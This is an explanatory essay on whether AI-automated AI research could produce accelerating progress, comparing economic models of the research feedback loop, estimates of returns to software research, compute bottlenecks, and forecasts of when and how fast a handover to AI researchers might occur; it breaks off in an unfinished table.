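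If a 1 percent better system does only 0.5 percent more research, the core loop's strength is 0.5λ, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. AI that does only part of the research could strengthen the loop enough if discoveries aren't getting much harder, and AI that does all of it could still fail to produce acceleration if they are. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good's argument.

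In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the link from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the model. Their paper's rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. For progress to accelerate, each additional point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. The estimate from Anthropic's staff surveys is about 9 percent, and the economists think those surveys overstate the benefit. They also think the figure has been rising, so the shortfall may not last.

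In some loops, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable and allow more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that the contributions of these economic loops add to that of the core loop. Suppose the core loop contributes 0.8, which is too little by itself to accelerate growth. If money spent on training and data contributes 0.15 and money spent on research computing contributes 0.1, the total is 1.05 and growth accelerates. In one of the economic loops, revenue buys a larger training run, which produces a better model and so more revenue, even without better software. The economists expect loops through the wider economy to be slower than the core loop, so two systems above the threshold could accelerate at very different speeds.

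Another feedback loop arises when a laboratory finds a way to run its models with less computing power, because it can then do more research with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat software for training models and software for running them as two sectors that can speed each other up. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in training software speeds up further work on it by 0.8 percent, and the figure for software that runs models is 0.7 percent. Neither sector would accelerate alone, because these effects fall short of 1 percent by 0.2 and 0.3. But improvements in each sector can also speed up work on the other, and both sectors accelerate if the product of these cross-effects exceeds the product of the shortfalls, which is 0.06. If each cross-effect is 0.3 percent for a 1 percent improvement, their product is 0.09 and both sectors accelerate. If each is 0.2 percent, the product is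 only 0.04 and growth slows.

The economists think this loop is currently weak. When METR had AI agents work on the NanoGPT contest, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing results for longer. If extra AI work adds so little, making it cheaper won't help much.

### More copies and wider abilities

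The condition that r exceeds 1 treats many copies of a weak AI as a substitute for a stronger one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this can't be right for research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

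Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of gains. An efficiency gain means AI does more research per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, which has much the same effect as running more copies. A capability gain means AI can do a larger share of research tasks. If an AI system starts writing better code for the same cost, Eth and Davidson would call it a capability gain, but Tadepalli counts it as an efficiency gain because the system could already write code.

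The two kinds of gains have different effects because research tasks depend on one another. Fast coding is of little use if nobody has chosen a sensible experiment. Consider an invented laboratory with 100 human researchers, and enough chips to do the work of another 100 on the half of the tasks that AI can handle. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At zero it can't do so at all, and Tadepalli's model applies to values below 1. If σ is 0.5, the best division of labour gives

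research output = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

where L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI work measured in researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The formula holds until α reaches X/(L+X). Beyond that point, output is simply L+X.

| Change | AI work (researchers) | Share of tasks AI can do | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| Efficiency only | 10,000 | 50% | 396 |
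| Capability only | 100 | 90% | 200 |
| Both | 10,000 | 90% | 5,525 |

A hundredfold efficiency gain less than doubles output, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. More AI work of the same kind could not raise output above 400. The capability gain by itself doesn't raise output in this example, because it spreads the same amount of AI work over more tasks, and the laboratory was already using all its workers well. With both gains, output rises nearly 28-fold.

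Tadepalli puts this research output into the growth equation in place of E, which gives two returns instead of one:

r_E = λη / β and r_C = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

r_E is the return through efficiency, and η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the software level rises by 1 percent. r_C is the return through capability, and μ is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. Dividing by 1−σ allows for how much relief each newly automated task brings. With σ at 0.5, halving the human-only share quadruples the most research the laboratory could do with unlimited AI work. In the long run, growth accelerates only if both returns are above 1, and the smaller one sets the rate.

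Suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.5, η is 1, μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.5. The capability return is 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.64, so each 10 percent gain eventually takes about 1.7 percent longer than the last. The efficiency return is 0.8 × 1 / 0.5, or 1.6. A forecaster who counted only copies would take this as r and wrongly predict acceleration, with each 10 percent gain taking about 2.8 percent less time than the last. Doubling η raises the efficiency return to 3.2 but doesn't change the long-run result. Doubling μ raises the capability return to 1.28, so growth accelerates and each 10 percent gain takes about 1.3 percent less time than the last.

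The weaker return may take a long time to slow growth. In the original case, if AI work starts out scarce relative to human work, efficiency gains relieve the main shortage and growth can speed up. Growth slows only after AI work becomes plentiful and the remaining human tasks limit it. A few years of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

Tadepalli's central estimates, 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, suggest the opposite imbalance. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of runs, and both returns were above 1 in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading that 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. If the model is roughly right, though, how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance is a better guide to takeoff than how quickly it learns new tasks.

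Cunningham and colleagues add loops together, so a strong loop can make up for a weak one, which isn't possible in Tadepalli's model. Much of the disagreement comes from the period each result covers. Cunningham and colleagues' condition uses the elasticities at one moment, and they expect some to fall if an input becomes scarce. Tadepalli works out the long-run outcome if some tasks always need people. A laboratory could therefore meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition today and still fail Tadepalli's in the long run.

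### When the assumptions fail

The growth equation uses one number for software quality, although AI may improve much faster at some things than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Gains in the narrow abilities are enough to speed up further gains, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while AI's usefulness in hospitals or law firms rose no faster than before. The economists consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, mainly in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. It might still spread to other abilities if, for example, a system built to optimise test scores found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere.

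Tadepalli's two numbers also don't separate better-than-human research judgment from efficiency. The model defines capability as the share of human research tasks that AI can do, so an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient. The model also always leaves some tasks to people, and Tadepalli considers it unsuitable for a world in which AI does all the research.

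Constant exponents are probably the least realistic assumption. Suppose λ exceeds β by 0.2 at first, and the difference falls by 0.1 with each tenfold rise in the software level. Growth accelerates until the software is 100 times as good, when the growth rate is about 58 percent above its starting value. The rate returns to that starting value when the software is 10,000 times as good. If the difference instead falls by 1 per tenfold rise, growth peaks when the software is only 58 percent better, at a rate about 5 percent above the starting one. Both cases begin with the same λ and β, so we couldn't distinguish them even with a perfect measurement of r today.

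AI's contribution to research may fade as the easy improvements run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly and cheaply picks the apples within its reach, but running it for longer doesn't help it reach higher ones. METR's NanoGPT results are consistent with this model. If this model is right, a forecaster who measured the feedback during an agent's first hours of work would greatly overestimate it. A better AI might still find improvements that the current one can't.

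The feedback also weakens if AI improves only one of several necessary parts. Suppose a training run has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only the second. At first, a 1 percent improvement in that stage makes the whole run about 0.5 percent more efficient. Once the second stage is ten times as efficient, another 1 percent improvement adds only about 0.09 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt because the loop can start above the threshold and then fall below it. Growth would pick up again if AI learned to improve the first stage too.

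Exponents can also change in ways that speed up AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A weak link from capability to research today is therefore poor evidence that the link will stay weak. But Eth and Davidson point out that r must eventually fall to zero as software nears the best that is physically possible on given hardware.

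Holding hardware fixed simplifies the derivation, but it could hide the main obstacle. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and better thinking may not make up for a shortage of experiments. In the extreme case, research effort stops rising however good the AI becomes, and the growth rate then falls as if E were constant, whatever the value of r. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI companies to estimate how well researchers and computing can replace each other. They found that the two replaced each other easily when they measured computing by the total used for research, but hardly at all when they measured it by the size of the largest experiments.

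Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and that AI could learn more from each experiment by designing it better. They still halve their estimate of r to allow for fixed hardware, which takes the lower end of their range below 1. Their reply works best if small experiments are enough. If researchers must test ideas at the scale of the largest models, and those models keep growing, more efficient software won't let them run more experiments.

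Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more computing power than is available for training. Research could then advance quickly without improving the models. But they also note that laboratories may have found so many algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to buy more chips. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs.

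The equation also assumes that every gain takes effect immediately, whereas a new model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson think this would delay acceleration more than prevent it, because a laboratory can use part of each gain to shorten training. For instance, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, the next run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing.

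In practice, laboratories keep buying chips, which makes rapid progress more likely but harder to interpret. Sunehag illustrates how fast the inputs are growing with GitHub, a site for sharing software, where developers and coding agents made more than five times as many code changes in September 2026 as a year earlier. Some of that code goes into training the next models. If progress accelerated under these conditions, it could be because r is above 1, or only because people and money were being added faster than ideas were getting harder to find.

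## Estimating the strength of the feedback from data

We need an estimate of r to separate feedback from the effect of more people and money. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate for years, the growth equation implies that r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort over those years.

### Taking the ratio

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of software progress, such as the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard.
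2. Measure how fast research effort grew over the same years.
3. Divide the doublings of software by the doublings of effort.
4. Correct the result for gains that came from elsewhere, and for conditions that will change once AI does the research.

Suppose software efficiency doubles 2.0 times a year and research effort doubles 1.6 times, so software becomes 4 times as efficient each year while effort becomes about 3 times as large. Then r is 2.0/1.6, or 1.25, and a loop driven by AI alone would accelerate. The calculation has to use doublings or logarithms, because dividing 4 by 3 doesn't give r.

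Small errors can reverse the conclusion. If software efficiency had really doubled 1.5 times a year, a 2.8-fold annual increase, r would be 0.94 and progress would slow.

Effort is hard to measure because AI research uses chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of all inputs, weighting each by its share of the research budget. An imaginary laboratory might spend 40 percent of its budget on researchers, whose number doubles 1.2 times a year, 55 percent on computing for experiments, which doubles 1.8 times, and 5 percent on running AI agents, which doubles 2.6 times. The weighted average is 1.6 doublings a year, as in the example. A forecaster who counted only the researchers would get 2.0/1.2, or 1.67, because they would credit people with progress that extra chips helped to produce.

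The shortcut also requires steady growth. If effort has just jumped, most of the resulting software gains are still to come, so the ratio is too low. This is now a practical problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Moore's law, chess and image recognition

The best-known evidence that discoveries get harder comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in several fields, including semiconductors and farming. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

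This result implies a high value of r, though people often cite it against takeoff. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the study's roughly four decades. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings, so r was about 5. Each doubling of the transistor count took about 15 percent more researchers than the last. Progress in chips didn't accelerate, because better chips did little to increase the number of people designing them.

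Eth and Davidson give similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware historically and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they think these may be somewhat too high. In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than income per person, which implies an r below 1. All these cases have diminishing returns, so we can infer little from diminishing returns alone about whether AI progress would accelerate.

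Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied how to make such estimates for software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Eth and Davidson report these central values from their research group, Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Image recognition, measured by training efficiency | 1.4 |
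| Linear programming, used for problems such as scheduling | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five values are above 1, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either acceleration or a slowdown. The estimate measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, so it leaves out their growing supply of chips and any change in their average ability. Whitfill and Wu say the study suggests r may be high enough for an explosion, though the evidence is imperfect and varies between fields.

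### From image recognition to AI research

Eth and Davidson consider the 1.4 for image recognition the most relevant of these values. They add that preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested a figure at least as high for language models. They argue that the 1.4 estimate leaves out two kinds of progress. Better prompts, short additional training and software tools around a model multiply the gains from better basic training, which might raise r by up to a factor of 2. A laboratory can also use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model instead of a cheaper one, which might double r again.

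Applying both adjustments in full would give 1.4 × 2 × 2, or 5.6. Eth and Davidson settle on a range of 1 to 4, then halve it to between 0.5 and 2 because the software loop would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. Only the 1.4 comes from a measurement, and each adjustment is large enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

Eth and Davidson also compare progress in algorithms generally with the growth of computing as a profession. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. But few programmers or graduates work on better algorithms, and Eth and Davidson give this estimate little weight.

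Even if r is above 1 now, it might fall before AI can do all the research. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the first AI able to replace human researchers should be close to the best possible software. People are simply the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and they show no sign of having reached a limit. Training such an AI will probably also take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests plenty of room for better training methods. These are good reasons to expect large further gains, but we can't infer from them how much research each gain will take.

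### What counts as software progress

Estimates of software progress in language models differ so much that the same growth in effort gives very different values of r. Cunningham and colleagues assume in a rough calculation that research effort triples each year, roughly in line with the growth of laboratory staff and chips. The table applies that assumption to several estimates they cite.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Resulting r |
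|---|---|---|
| Methods for basic training, small runs | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Methods for basic training, largest runs | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Basic training as a whole | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row. The tenfold estimate comes from Anson Ho, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production* and reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. His 80 percent range is 2-fold to 50-fold a year, which corresponds to r from 0.6 to 3.6.

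The estimates vary widely partly because data is scarce. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and models soon master the tests that researchers would need to track progress over long periods. Researchers commonly compare models of similar ability and measure how fast the computing power used to train them falls. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computing power. Extending that one comparison to a year gives an absurd gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

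More complex statistical models avoid such results but need stronger assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient, but Ho finds the two designs too similar to account for that. Training text has changed a great deal, from barely sorted web pages to carefully filtered collections, with much of the text written by other models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent as much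 training computing. The apparent efficiency gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the computing that trained the larger model.

OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Ho. If such spending is growing faster than the rest of the research budget, a forecaster who leaves it out will overestimate r. But better data could be part of a feedback loop. If AI systems can write good training problems and check the answers, they may produce the progress that people now buy from data companies.

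The most serious error comes from methods, such as the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. With these methods, gains from buying more chips can be mistaken for software progress. In the first two rows of the table, r is 0.4 in small runs and 0.8 in the largest, which shows how much this might matter. Eth and Davidson make a related point about their own estimate. Each new scale of hardware gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, which a feedback loop on fixed hardware wouldn't provide.

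Ho thinks that faster software progress makes a takeoff on fixed hardware more likely than earlier studies implied, but that dependence on scale makes it less likely. On balance, he considers such a takeoff less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence, but he doesn't rule it out. Scale can't explain all of the progress, because models improved considerably in the year before his review without much growth in the computing power used for training.

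### Can better thinking replace experiments?

How much a shortage of experiments would slow AI research depends on how well research labour can replace computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can measure this as well. Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula

E = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where E is research effort, K is computing for research, L is human and AI labour, and γ is the weight on computing. Suppose γ is 0.4 and all three quantities start at 1. The table shows how far effort rises if labour increases while computing stays fixed.

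| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | 63 |
| 2.58 | 5.6 | 46 | 441 |

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling no matter how much labour AI provides. Growth can then accelerate in the long run only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because people alone could then have produced an explosion.

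When σ is 1, progress accelerates only if r times the weight on labour exceeds 1. With the illustrative r of 1.25 and a weight of 0.6, the product is 0.75, so progress slows. When σ is above 1, labour matters more as it becomes more plentiful, and the original condition on r applies in the long run, though it may not at first. With σ at 2.58 and r at 1.25, progress would slow until AI had raised research labour about fivefold, and then accelerate.

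To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If computing can easily substitute for researchers, companies should have moved strongly toward computing. The basic version of the model indicates that they did, with an estimated σ of 2.58. At that value, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to computing prices goes with about 28 percent more computing per employee.

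The other version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so it replaces total research computing with the number of experiments a company could run near that size. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the same data imply that extra AI labour is either a good substitute for computing or almost no substitute at all, depending on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

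We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A constant error in that fraction wouldn't change σ, but a change in the fraction over time would. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. It also puts essentially the same computing figures on both sides of the regression, which helps explain the very close fit. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

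Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to cope with the shortage of experiments. AI researchers could find errors before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and combine its results with those of every earlier experiment. They could work more on prompts and software tools, which need little computing power. They could also predict the results of large runs from small ones, as OpenAI did for some properties of GPT-4.

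Predicting the results of large training runs from small ones may help less than it seems to. If a laboratory can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, it can do 1,000 experiments with the compute of one. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind raises the level of research effort without changing the condition for acceleration. To change that condition, AI systems would have to keep getting better at such predictions, which people find difficult. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small tests but fail in large ones. Conversely, training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very valuable with larger models.

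A ceiling can also be too high to matter for some time. Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research output when only people can do some of the tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and a tenth of tasks remain human, unlimited AI work on the other tasks raises output to 100 times what the people could produce alone. If only a hundredth remain human, the ceiling is 10,000 times.

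Better evidence would come from asking laboratories what they would give up, as OpenAI did when it asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's computing or 40 percent of its staff. If the two losses are equally bad and σ is 1, these answers imply a weight of about 0.59 on computing and 0.41 on labour. Multiplying the illustrative r of 1.25 by 0.41 gives 0.51, well below the threshold. This rough calculation relies on opinions about small changes, and it doesn't show what would happen with 1,000 times the labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying teams' labour and computing, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

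Until someone runs such an experiment, growth in computing will make the evidence hard to interpret. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' abilities.

### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, expects AI to improve very rapidly but doubts that it will take off. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop links to a paper at the Elasticity Institute, the group Cunningham and colleagues belong to, so the chart is almost certainly based on their model.

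That model multiplies three quantities:

- the growth in software from a given growth in research effort
- the increase in research effort from a more capable model
- the increase in a model's capability from better software

Growth accelerates if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity at 1 because they take both software efficiency and research effort to triple each year. For the third, they use the historical relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which implies that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points. To keep the loop going, those 7 points must triple research effort, so their threshold is an increase in research effort of roughly 15 percent per point.

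The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, better models would have to raise research effort about ninefold each year to meet the threshold.

The 9 percent estimate compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's.

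Different measures of AI's usefulness can account for most of the gap. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that is a gain of 2.1 to 4.4 percent per point, which is about 3 to 7 times too weak.

Another method in the paper gives a similar answer. It treats one more point on the index as equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more AI workers, then multiplies that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share were 10 percent, each point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent, which is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. This matches Naam's range, but Naam may have used other inputs. The 10 percent is also invented, and no laboratory publishes the real share.

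An average over 16 points may also hide the recent increase that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Suppose AI raised productivity by a total of 1.3 times over the first 8 points and about 3.1 times over the next 8. The total is still fourfold, but the gain in the second half averages 15 percent per point, which is already at the threshold. In their METR note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

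Naam and Eth and Davidson are partly describing different stages of automation.

| | Eth and Davidson | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | AI does all of it | People do it with current AI |
| Growth in software from 1% growth in effort | 0.5% to 2% | 1% |
| Growth in effort from 1% better software | 1% | about 0.6% |
| Strength of the loop | 0.5 to 2 | about 0.6 |

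On the same scale, Naam's estimate is 0.1 to 0.2. Eth and Davidson assume that effort rises in proportion to software, because they count software as twice as good when the AI does twice as much research. A weak loop today is compatible with that assumption, since people still do much of the work. If full automation raised the figure from 0.6 to 1, the loop in the right-hand column would be exactly at the threshold, and the result would depend on the uncertain estimates of software progress.

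But Naam also doubts that full automation would be enough, arguing in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents finish many problems faster but bring smaller and smaller increases in the difficulty of the problems they can solve. Eth and Davidson estimate r from the growth of a human research workforce, whose members have different ideas. If a thousand copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people would, λ is lower for AI than for people and the historical r is too high for AI.

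Naam acknowledges that he would like more experimental evidence on large groups of agents. The existing evidence applies most directly to a single hard problem. A laboratory, however, has thousands of separate experiments to design, run and check, and extra agents can easily share that work. They would help much less if progress depended on a few difficult new ideas. The NanoGPT records support Eth and Davidson because they came mostly from shallow or moderate ideas, but METR's agents soon ran out of improvements on the same task, which supports Naam.

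In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also thinks that test scores overstate how useful new models are for research. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of research tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. If this continues, each additional point on the index will do less for research than the scores suggest, and the loop could stay weak even while models improve quickly on tests.

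## When self-improvement begins and how fast it goes

A forecaster who knew r exactly would still not know when the handover will happen or how fast progress will be afterwards. The handover is the point at which AI starts contributing more to AI progress than humans do. It depends on different inputs from takeoff, though people often talk about the two as one event, and a forecaster can get one right and the other badly wrong.

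### When AI's contribution overtakes the human one

One equation is enough to separate the two. Let a be an AI system's ability, in points on some scale, and let it grow at the rate

da/dt = h + k·a

People add h points a year to the system's ability, and the system adds k points a year for each point it already has. (This k is a yearly rate, not Yudkowsky's return on cognitive reinvestment.) Suppose the system starts from zero, h is 1 and k is 0.1 a year. Ability after t years is then 10 × (e^(0.1t) − 1), and the system adds as much per year as people do when its ability reaches 10 points, after 6.9 years.

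Progress does not change dramatically at handover, when ability is rising by 2 points a year, twice as fast as at the start. Ability then takes four years to double. Later doublings take longer, approaching 6.9 years, as the growth rate falls from 20 percent a year at handover towards 10 percent.

A small change to the equation, with the system contributing 0.01·a² points a year instead of 0.1·a, leads to a very different future, even though handover still comes at 10 points and only a year later.

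| Rise in ability | Years if AI adds 0.1·a | Years if AI adds 0.01·a² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 (handover) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 10 to 20 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 to 40 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 40 to 80 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 80 to 160 | 6.4 | 0.6 |

In the right-hand column, ability goes to infinity after 15.7 years. Handover is therefore not the same as takeoff, and an observer who knew the exact date of handover couldn't use it to predict which column would follow.

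With the original equation, the handover date depends only on k. Twice as many people would still reach handover after 6.9 years, because the AI they built would also be twice as able. Handover comes later if the human side keeps growing. If h rises at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, handover takes 10 years. If h rises at 20 percent, handover never comes, because AI's share of the progress approaches half without reaching it, even though progress is faster than ever. The growth of h matters because laboratories are still hiring people and buying chips very quickly.

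Real contributions can't simply be added together, since a researcher and an AI agent may do together what neither could do alone. A workable test is that handover has arrived if the same people and chips would progress half as fast without AI. If Hall is right that AIs must first form a research community, k would stay close to zero for any single system of ordinary ability.

To estimate a date, forecasters often extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that this length at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people several months. That is about seven doublings after the paper's publication in September 2026. At the older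 pace, the same doublings would take until late 2030.

### The pace at handover

In 2021 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued against Yudkowsky that when AI takes over research from people, progress will at first continue at about the pace people had already reached. His argument was that AI gets better at research gradually. If self-improving AI were much faster than people on the day it took over, a somewhat weaker AI would have matched them earlier, and the handover would have happened then. Christiano expected software efficiency to double about once a year with people doing the work, every six months once AI did most of it, and faster and faster after that. The handover equation gives the same factor of two, since the pace doubles when AI contributes as much as people do.

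Yudkowsky replied that growing ability can achieve almost nothing until it passes some level and then achieve a great deal, as happened when human ancestors became human. He compared asking what weaker systems should already have achieved to asking for a forecast of global warming at the stage of *Homo erectus*. Christiano interprets the same history differently, and thinks human culture overtook biological evolution at about the time the two were working at similar speeds.

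Steam engines partly fit both accounts. A locomotive that lacks a vital valve moves only as fast as people can push it, but soon reaches full speed once it has the valve. But the first steam engines could only pump water and wasted most of their fuel, and engineers took about a century to progress from them to a locomotive.

If ability rises smoothly, Christiano's argument is hard to reject, but it only establishes how fast research goes at the moment of handover. Suppose AI does its share of research tasks 100 times as fast as people, who still do the rest. When AI can do half of the tasks, research goes about twice as fast as it did without AI. At 90 percent of tasks it goes about 9 times as fast, at 99 percent about 50 times, and at 100 percent 100 times. Research is therefore going at a modest pace at handover, as Christiano expected, but most of the speed-up comes with the last few tasks,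 which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. How abrupt the speed-up looks depends on how long AI takes to get from doing half of the tasks to doing all of them.

### Davidson's 2023 model of gradual automation

Tom Davidson, who later wrote with Eth, tried to estimate that interval in a 2023 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

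In the model, the length of this period depends on how much more effective compute is needed to train the more capable AI and how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson's best guess was that it would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Growth comes from higher spending, better chips and better software, and automation gradually speeds up the last two. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year in this period and could grow 100-fold. A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at 100-fold.

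Davidson had reasons to think the distance might be shorter or longer. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large needs about ten times as much computing power to train, which suggests a shorter distance. But AI might do the first 20 percent of tasks by using its unusual strengths, such as memory and tireless attention, and the rest might be much harder.

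He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three months at 10 percent, shorter than one year at 25 percent, three years at 50 percent and ten years at 80 percent. In his simulations, automation shortened the interval by a factor of about 2.5. Lowering his middle estimate of the total computing needed for human-level AI by a factor of 100,000 raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year from 25 to 40 percent.

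The model is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson thought in 2023 that AI couldn't yet readily do even 1 percent of cognitive tasks, and he considered human-level AI unlikely by 2030. He was right that AI research would become automated well before the rest of the economy. This makes his definition less useful, because the share of the world's tasks that AI can do is a poor measure of a feedback loop inside a few companies. The model also left out shortages of training data and the time people need to move to new work when AI takes over their tasks.

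### From an exponent to a number of months

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate what happens once AI does all AI research. They first estimate how many AI researchers there would be. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10^13 tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million AI researchers, though this could be off by up to a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing to run than today's models.

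Chan and colleagues model the feedback loop with the growth equation, setting research effort proportional to the software level, so each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast training has become more efficient. Adding up the first ten doubling times gives the time for software to become about 1,000 times as good.

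| λ−β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings | The tenth alone | Ten doublings after an eightfold initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
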